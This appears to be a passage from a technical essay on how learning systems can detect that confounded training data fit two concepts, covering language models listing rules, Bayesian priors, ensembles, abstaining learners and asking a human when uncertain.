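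*Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) reports that common uncertainty measures become much less reliable on ambiguous questions. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) notes that high uncertainty doesn't imply an ambiguous task, since a clear problem may be too hard for the model. Rewording the question and comparing the answers can also miss ambiguity, because a paraphrase may allow only one interpretation (*Detect Before You Disambiguate*, 2026).

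### When a model can list both readings

Unlike an image classifier, a language model can answer a direct question about its examples. A capable model shown [2, 5] → 2 and [4, 3] → 4 may well reply that the rule could be "even" or "first". Before any fine-tuning run, a developer could routinely ask a language model which rules fit the data. The developer would not need conflict inputs or have to suspect a particular feature beforehand. This check would probably work for a dataset like HappyFaces, where people find both concepts obvious, and it seems well worth doing.

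A list of rules that fit the examples does not show which rule a network trained on them uses. If a language model listed both expression and text as rules that fit HappyFaces, the image classifier would be no less confident about a smiling face marked SAD. The list also would not flag that image when the classifier received it.

The same gap can exist when one model both lists the rules that fit and labels new inputs. It does these tasks in response to different prompts, and nothing in ordinary training makes the list affect the labels. GPT-4.1 judged three-quarters of the ambiguous questions ambiguous but almost never asked about them. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) also notes that the rule a model states may not match the way it classifies. Fine-tuning adds a further difficulty, because the training examples are no longer in the prompt for the model to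 inspect.

Some evidence suggests that the network represents both readings internally. In the number-list test, Yang and colleagues looked for attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) whose outputs could be translated into words related to a rule, such as "first" and "starting". Ambiguous examples weakened the signals for "even" and activated those for "first". *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) reports that a few neurons indicate whether a question is ambiguous. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026), which mixed one false example with many correct ones, suggests that models encode both rules but can fail to choose the correct one.

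A developer might be able to build a warning from such signals. However, Yang and colleagues searched for words connected with rules they already knew, so their method would not find an unsuspected rule. The most direct test of the reply would be to fine-tune a model on fully confounded examples, then compare its confidence on conflict inputs with the rules it lists when asked. None of these studies did this.

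Developers can also train a model to point out ambiguity without being asked. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, rewarded models for giving several interpretations of an ambiguous request, each with its own answer, and for not inventing extra interpretations of clear ones. The trained models covered more of the valid answers than the baseline methods did. This required training data with several correct answers for ambiguous requests. A confounded training set has only one label for each input, so a model could not learn to do this from it.

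## Whether exact Bayesian inference would report the ambiguity

Training returns one classifier, and an ensemble contains only the few that its training runs find. Exact Bayesian inference would keep every hypothesis that fits the data and weight each one by its probability, so it would not lose the smile concept just because the word was easier to learn. Nobody can do the full calculation for a large network, but small examples show how well it would reveal the ambiguity. It would never rule out either concept, but its predictions on conflict inputs would look uncertain only if the two concepts had similar prior probabilities.

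### Prior odds and posterior odds

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability before any data. It then multiplies that probability by the likelihood, the probability that the hypothesis gives to the observed labels. For the word concept W, the smile concept S and the training data D,

P(W | D) / P(S | D) = [P(W) / P(S)] × [P(D | W) / P(D | S)]

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds after seeing the data. In a confounded training set, both concepts give every label the same probability, so the last ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. This holds for any number of images. It also holds with random labelling errors, as long as the error rate is the same under both concepts.

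The answer on a conflict input therefore depends entirely on the prior. One well-known prior gives a hypothesis that takes K bits to describe a weight of 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight. This is the idea behind Solomonoff induction, an idealised theory of prediction. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) describes its prior as including all hypotheses consistent with the data but favouring the simpler ones.

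If the smile concept takes d more bits to describe than the word concept, the odds are 2^d to 1 in favor of the word concept. The table shows the result for a smiling face marked SAD, assuming these are the only two hypotheses. The last column gives the measure of disagreement used earlier for ensembles.

| Extra bits for the smile concept | Odds in favour of the word | Probability of "sad" | Disagreement |
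|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 1 bit |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 88.9% | 0.50 bits |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.90% | 0.011 bits |
| 20 | About a million to 1 | 99.9999% | 0.00002 bits |

On ordinary images the two concepts agree, so the probability of the correct label is 100%. A user would notice a fall to 88.9% but probably not a fall to 99.90%. Gradient training also gave low confidence only for near ties, but longer training could remove this low confidence. Under exact Bayesian inference, only a labeled conflict image can remove it.

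A few such labels are enough to change the answer. If labels are always right, one smiling SAD face labelled "happy" rules out the word concept and raises the probability of the smile concept from 0.1% (odds of 1,024 to 1 against) to 100%. If 5% of labels are wrong, each such image multiplies the odds in favour of the smile concept by 19, so three images raise its probability from 0.1% to 87%.

### How much the table depends on its assumptions

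The table counts one program for each concept, but many programs can compute the same concept, and a concept's prior weight is the sum of its programs' weights. Suppose the word concept has one program of 100 bits and the smile concept has sixteen of 110 bits. The sixteen together weigh as much as one program of 106 bits, so the gap is 6 bits and the probability of "sad" is 98.5%. The coding theorem limits this effect. In a suitable general-purpose language, the total weight of all programs for a given output is at most a constant times the weight of the shortest one. But in a confounded training set, more data never make that constant matter less.

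In the two-feature example, four rules fit the training images: follow the word, follow the smile, answer "happy" only if both features are happy, and answer "happy" if either is. The last two disagree about a smiling face marked SAD, so including them moves the prediction slightly towards 50%. If the smile rule is 10 bits longer than the word rule and the last two rules are each 12 bits longer than the word rule, the probability of "sad" falls from 99.90% to 99.88%.

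The number of rival rules could matter more with real photographs. If 1,024 different rules were each 10 bits longer than the word rule and all labelled the conflict image "happy", their combined weight would equal that of the word rule. Mingard and colleagues point out that the number of possible functions grows with complexity K as 2^K, as fast as the prior shrinks. Complex rules may therefore not be negligible as a group, although most would not fit the training labels.

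The choice of description language is a more serious weakness. Switching from one general-purpose language to another changes the length of any description by at most the length of a translator. In most uses of Bayesian inference, enough data make that constant unimportant. But confounded concepts fit the data equally well however much there is, so the constant always affects their relative probabilities, and equally valid languages can give very different results. Suppose a language has 256 built-in functions, each of which takes 8 bits to name. If reading a caption and detecting a smile are both built in, each concept gets a probability of 50%. If only caption reading is built in and a smile detector takes 2,000 bits to write out, the probability of "happy" is practically zero.

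The prior can also fail to match how often developers want each concept. A learner with a 10-bit gap is calibrated if only one in 1,025 developers who collect such images wants an emotion detector. If half of them do, the learner is 99.90% confident and wrong half the time. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simplicity prior is a poor choice for hard problems, because a simple solution to a problem that has puzzled engineers for decades probably relies on a superficial feature. It recommends a prior that gives simple solutions less weight, and uses a low-capacity network to detect shortcuts in a dataset. This would help a developer who wanted an emotion detector. However, a strong preference for the complex concept would fail a developer who wanted to read captions, and it would hide the ambiguity as much as a strong preference for the simple one.

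### Whether more data make the posterior collapse

In their critique of methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, Li and colleagues argue that with unlimited in-distribution data, the Bayesian posterior over a model's parameters collapses and the model becomes extremely confident in them, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They illustrate this with a linear layer that classifies airplanes, dogs and trucks using features from a ResNet-18. They approximated the posterior with a bell curve around its peak (the Laplace approximation). As the training set grew, the posterior contracted and performance worsened, approaching that of a single set of weights.

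The posterior collapses to one point only if the data can distinguish every hypothesis from every other. Statisticians call a parameter non-identified when the data cannot determine it. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the statistician Philip Dawid's definition, which splits the parameters into two parts. The second part is non-identified if, once the first is known, the data add nothing to prior knowledge of the second. This happens exactly when the likelihood does not depend on the second part. In HappyFaces, the choice between "word" and "smile" is a non-identified parameter.

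Several results describe what happens instead of collapse:

- *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) proves, under certain conditions, that the posterior concentrates around the identified set, which contains every parameter value compatible with the true distribution of the data. For HappyFaces, that set would include both concepts.
- *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) studies mixtures of models in which the data only partly determine the answer. The limiting probability of an added restriction is never zero or one, so no amount of data can fully refute or fully support it.
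- *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) notes that a prior can restore identification by putting all its weight on a single point of the identified set. The certainty then comes from the prior.

So the claim by Li and colleagues doesn't hold for perfectly confounded concepts. Their practical worry is still partly justified, because a classifier with adjustable weights can become more confident without settling on one concept. Suppose each weight in the linear classifier from the two-feature example has a bell-curve prior with a standard deviation of 1. The training images only give information about 3a + b, so a − 3b, which shifts reliance between the word and the smile, keeps its prior distribution however many images there are.

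But more images shift the posterior toward larger values of 3a + b, and under this prior, as with the maximum-margin solution, large values come mostly from weights that follow the word. Under the prior, about 20% of the weights that fit the training images follow the smile. Their posterior share falls to about 8% after ten images and about 0.15% after 1,000.

This is consistent with the derivation, which assumes that the two concepts give the labels equal probability. Here the weights that follow the smile give the correct labels a slightly lower probability on average, and these small differences compound across images. If the likelihood depended only on whether each label was right, with a fixed error rate, the share among weights that fit would stay at 20%. Two Bayesian learners can therefore treat the same confounded images differently, depending on whether their hypotheses are rules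 or settings of weights.

### Is a trained network close to a Bayesian one?

The bias of random weights towards simple functions acts as a network's prior. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* measured this prior for functions of seven yes-or-no inputs (there are about 3 × 10^38 such functions) and found that, with typical starting weights, a function of complexity K has a prior probability close to 2^(−K). The researchers then trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations, which leaves 2^64 functions that fit the training data. They note that, for a fixed training set, these functions differ in posterior probability only because their priors differ, which is the result derived above for two concepts.

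Their Bayesian calculation also predicted the main trends in the complexity of the functions that gradient training found. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) reports that, for a range of networks and datasets, the probability that stochastic gradient descent finds a function correlates closely with that function's Bayesian posterior probability. Differences remain between gradient descent and Bayesian inference. In their tests on networks with binary weights, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko found that gradient descent reached quite atypical solutions.

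If the correspondence holds even roughly, one training run is like one random draw from the posterior, so a single network's confidence need not reflect the posterior's uncertainty. With a gap of 3 bits, one network in nine would follow the smile, and all nine could be nearly certain of their answers, even though the Bayesian average is 88.9%. An ensemble recovers some of the uncertainty by drawing several times. But with a gap of 10 bits, an ensemble of 100 networks would have a 91% chance of containing none that followed the smile. These experiments recorded the networks' labels, so they do not test their confidence.

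Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues came much closer to exact inference in real networks in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021). They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive method, to draw many sets of weights from the posterior, and averaged the predictions. They compared this average with the predictions of the single most probable set of weights, which ordinary training approximates.

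The paper explains the results using the corner pixels of MNIST images, which are always black. The weights on these pixels are multiplied by zero during training, so the data provide no information about them and their posterior equals their prior. The Bayesian average therefore uses random values for these weights, which affect the prediction if noise brightens the corners of a test image. An ordinary network ignores the noise because the most probable value of these weights is zero. On heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 photographs, the Bayesian average was 44% accurate and the single network 69%, although the Bayesian average had been about 5 points better on ordinary photographs.

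Izmailov and colleagues prove the same for the first layer's weights along any direction in which all the training inputs have the same value. In the two-feature example, one such direction is the word feature minus three times the smile feature, which is 0 on every training image but −6 on a smiling face marked SAD. Bayesian averaging therefore preserves uncertainty about the weights along the direction in which the conflict image differs from the training images. The single most probable solution instead sets that part of the weights to zero, which gives the familiar three-to-one ratio.

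Their remedy for the noise problem would remove this warning. They propose a prior that lets the first layer's weights vary only slightly in directions where the training data do not vary. The prior made Bayesian networks more robust to many kinds of noise. In the two-feature example, it would make weights that favour the smile very improbable and restore the classifier's confidence in "sad". Such a prior, based only on the training inputs, can fail to distinguish a useless corner pixel from an unused smile.

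In one test, the confounding was complete. Ten pixels in each training image identified the digit perfectly, and the test images lacked this cue. The table gives accuracy and the geometric mean probability of the correct digit, calculated from the reported log-likelihoods.

| Method | Fully connected: accuracy | Fully connected: probability | Convolutional: accuracy | Convolutional: probability |
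|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 88.7% | 59% | 48.6% | 11% |
| Ensemble of ten | 88.7% | 59% | 73.0% | 35% |
| Bayesian average | 90.8% | 55% | 64.3% | 27% |
| Bayesian average, modified prior | 87.0% | 32% | 64.4% | 23% |

Bayesian averaging helped the convolutional network considerably, though less than the ensemble did, and made little difference for the fully connected network. The cue was missing, which is an easier case than a conflicting cue because no pixels indicated a wrong digit. Izmailov and colleagues leave a deeper study of spurious correlations to later work.

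### When a question is worth its cost

Whether a probability of 99.90% leads to a warning depends on what the system does with it. A system that asks for help whenever confidence falls below 90% would stay silent. A system that compares costs should ask whenever

probability of error × cost of an error > cost of a question

With a 10-bit gap, the probability that "sad" is wrong is 1 in 1,025. If an error is as bad as asking 10,000 questions, the expected harm from answering equals that of asking 9.8 questions. The system should therefore ask one question first, even though it is 99.90% confident. At this ratio, asking remains worthwhile for gaps of up to about 13 bits.

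One answer also settles later conflict images. The table shows how many times more than a question an error must cost before asking pays.

| Extra bits | One conflict image expected | 100 conflict images expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 1,025 | 10 |
| 20 | About 1,050,000 | About 10,500 |

The rule works only if the probability reflects the system's evidence. A gradient-trained linear classifier with 99.99% confidence on training images gives the conflict image a 0.06% chance of being "happy". If an error is 10,000 times as bad as asking a question, the expected loss from answering "sad" is about 6 questions, so the system asks. After further training raises its confidence on training images to 99.9999%, the expected loss is about 0.2 questions and the system answers "sad", although it has received no new information.

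### Learners that may decline to answer

Another approach forbids errors and limits how often the learner can decline to answer. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines this framework, called KWIK. The learner receives an input and either predicts the output or returns "I don't know", after which it sees the output. A single prediction outside a set margin of error fails the whole run. A KWIK algorithm must keep the chance of failure below a chosen limit and the number of "I don't know" responses below a fixed bound, even if an adversary picks the inputs. According to *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017), KWIK would be a special case of the cost rule if the learner received the correct label in every round, with an infinite cost for errors and a finite cost for abstaining.

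For a finite list of hypotheses and noiseless labels, the enumeration algorithm is simple:

1. Keep every hypothesis that agrees with all the labels so far.
2. If they all give the same answer for the new input, give that answer.
3. Otherwise return "I don't know", observe the label and delete the hypotheses it contradicts.

Each question deletes at least one hypothesis, so a list of n hypotheses needs at most n − 1 questions. With only the word and smile concepts on the list, the learner answers every ordinary image, asks about the first conflict image and never asks again. It doesn't use description lengths, so it would ask the same question whether they differed by 20 bits or were equal.

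The original paper gives the example of a bar where one patron starts fights and another prevents them. With 20 regulars, there are about a million possible groups but only 380 pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the owner can learn to predict fights with fewer than 380 questions.

The learner doesn't always need a list. If the output is a weighted sum of d features and there is no noise, the learner can answer whenever the new input is a combination of inputs it has already seen, and it needs at most d questions. In the two-feature example, the conflict image is not on the line that contains both training images, so the learner would return "I don't know". Noise increases the number of questions needed. Even estimating a single coin's bias to within 10 percentage points with 95% reliability takes 185 questions by the paper's bound.

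This approach scales poorly. Learning a rule that requires every feature in some unknown subset of n features to be present may take a number of questions that grows as 2^(n/2), or about a million for 40 features. A neural network can represent far more rules than there are subsets of those features. For almost any new photograph, some settings of its weights fit all the training labels but give opposite answers, so a learner that waited for all such settings to agree would ask about nearly every photograph.

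Taylor and colleagues add that KWIK's guarantees hold only if the list of hypotheses includes a correct one. They mention a version without this assumption, but it can need exponentially many labels even for linear rules. Other researchers have relaxed the ban on errors, for example by allowing a fixed number.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves a general limit of this kind for an agent that can ask a mentor for help and must avoid irreparable mistakes. In the worst case, any algorithm either keeps asking at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that is learnable in the standard sense, the paper gives an algorithm whose shortfall against the mentor and rate of asking both approach zero over time.

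Their agent decides when to ask by assuming that the mentor's action for one input is nearly as good for a similar input. This assumption is harder to satisfy for conflict images. In the two-feature example, a smiling SAD face is only 2 units from an unsmiling one, but if the developer meant expression, copying the label from one to the other is completely wrong. The assumption can still hold, but only if its constant is large enough to allow a small change in input to make a large difference to how good an action is.

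### A prior with a grain of truth

Jessica Taylor's MIRI talk from 2016 approaches the problem from the Bayesian side and allows for a wrong prior. The system has a prior Q over rules, while the rules it will actually meet come from an unknown prior P. The goal is to do almost as well, on average over P, as a system that knew P from the start. This is hopeless if Q and P are unrelated, so Taylor adds a "grain of truth" condition:

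Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every rule f

A rule that is probable under P must therefore have some weight under Q. Taylor and colleagues express the same idea by describing Q as a mixture of a good distribution and some others, where the system has no information about which one is good.

The condition limits how much a wrong prior can hurt. For any policy with non-negative costs, P(f) ≤ kQ(f) implies

expected cost under P ≤ k × expected cost under Q

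Suppose Q gives the smile concept a probability of 1 in 1,025, but half of all developers want an emotion detector. The condition then holds with k = 512.5. The system calculates a 0.1% chance that "sad" is wrong, and multiplying by k gives 50%, the true figure. A cautious system would apply the cost rule to the multiplied probability and ask about the conflict image even if an error were only slightly more than twice as bad as asking a question.

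In practice nobody knows k, and guessing a large k means asking many questions, but the number can still be finite. Suppose labels are noiseless and the system asks whenever each of the two answers has at least 0.05% of the surviving prior weight. Each reply then removes at least 0.05% of that weight. Correct labels never remove the true concept's weight, so if that concept started with 1/1,025 of the total, the system can ask at most about 14,000 questions, however many images it sees. Taylor called the work unfinished but said early results suggested that such systems can do well in at least some settings, including online supervised learning.

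Cohen and Hutter (2021) later developed a similar idea in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their Bayesian imitator deliberately underestimates the probability of each action, and the leftover probability is its chance of asking the demonstrator. One way to underestimate is to take the lowest probability that any plausible concept gives the action. On a smiling face marked SAD, the word concept gives "happy" zero probability and the smile concept gives "sad" zero probability, so both minimums are zero and the imitator would certainly ask. On an ordinary image the concepts agree, so it would not ask. Cohen and Hutter prove that queries quickly become rare, and that events that would have been unlikely if the demonstrator had been acting have a limited probability when the imitator acts.

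*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) likewise bounds the risk of an action using the worst plausible theory instead of the average. It proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior probability. A system with a low enough plausibility cutoff will therefore probably still consider the true theory. With perfect confounding, the smile concept's probability does not fall at all, so any cutoff below 1 in 1,025 keeps it.

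All these methods work only if the neglected concept is among the hypotheses. Discussing the story of the tank classifier, Taylor and colleagues note that a Bayesian system could become uncertain about a tank photographed in unusual light if it had a variable for how much brightness matters, but that choosing the right variables is hard. If Q gives the smile concept no weight, no value of k satisfies the condition, and the system will label every smiling face marked SAD as "sad" with complete confidence.
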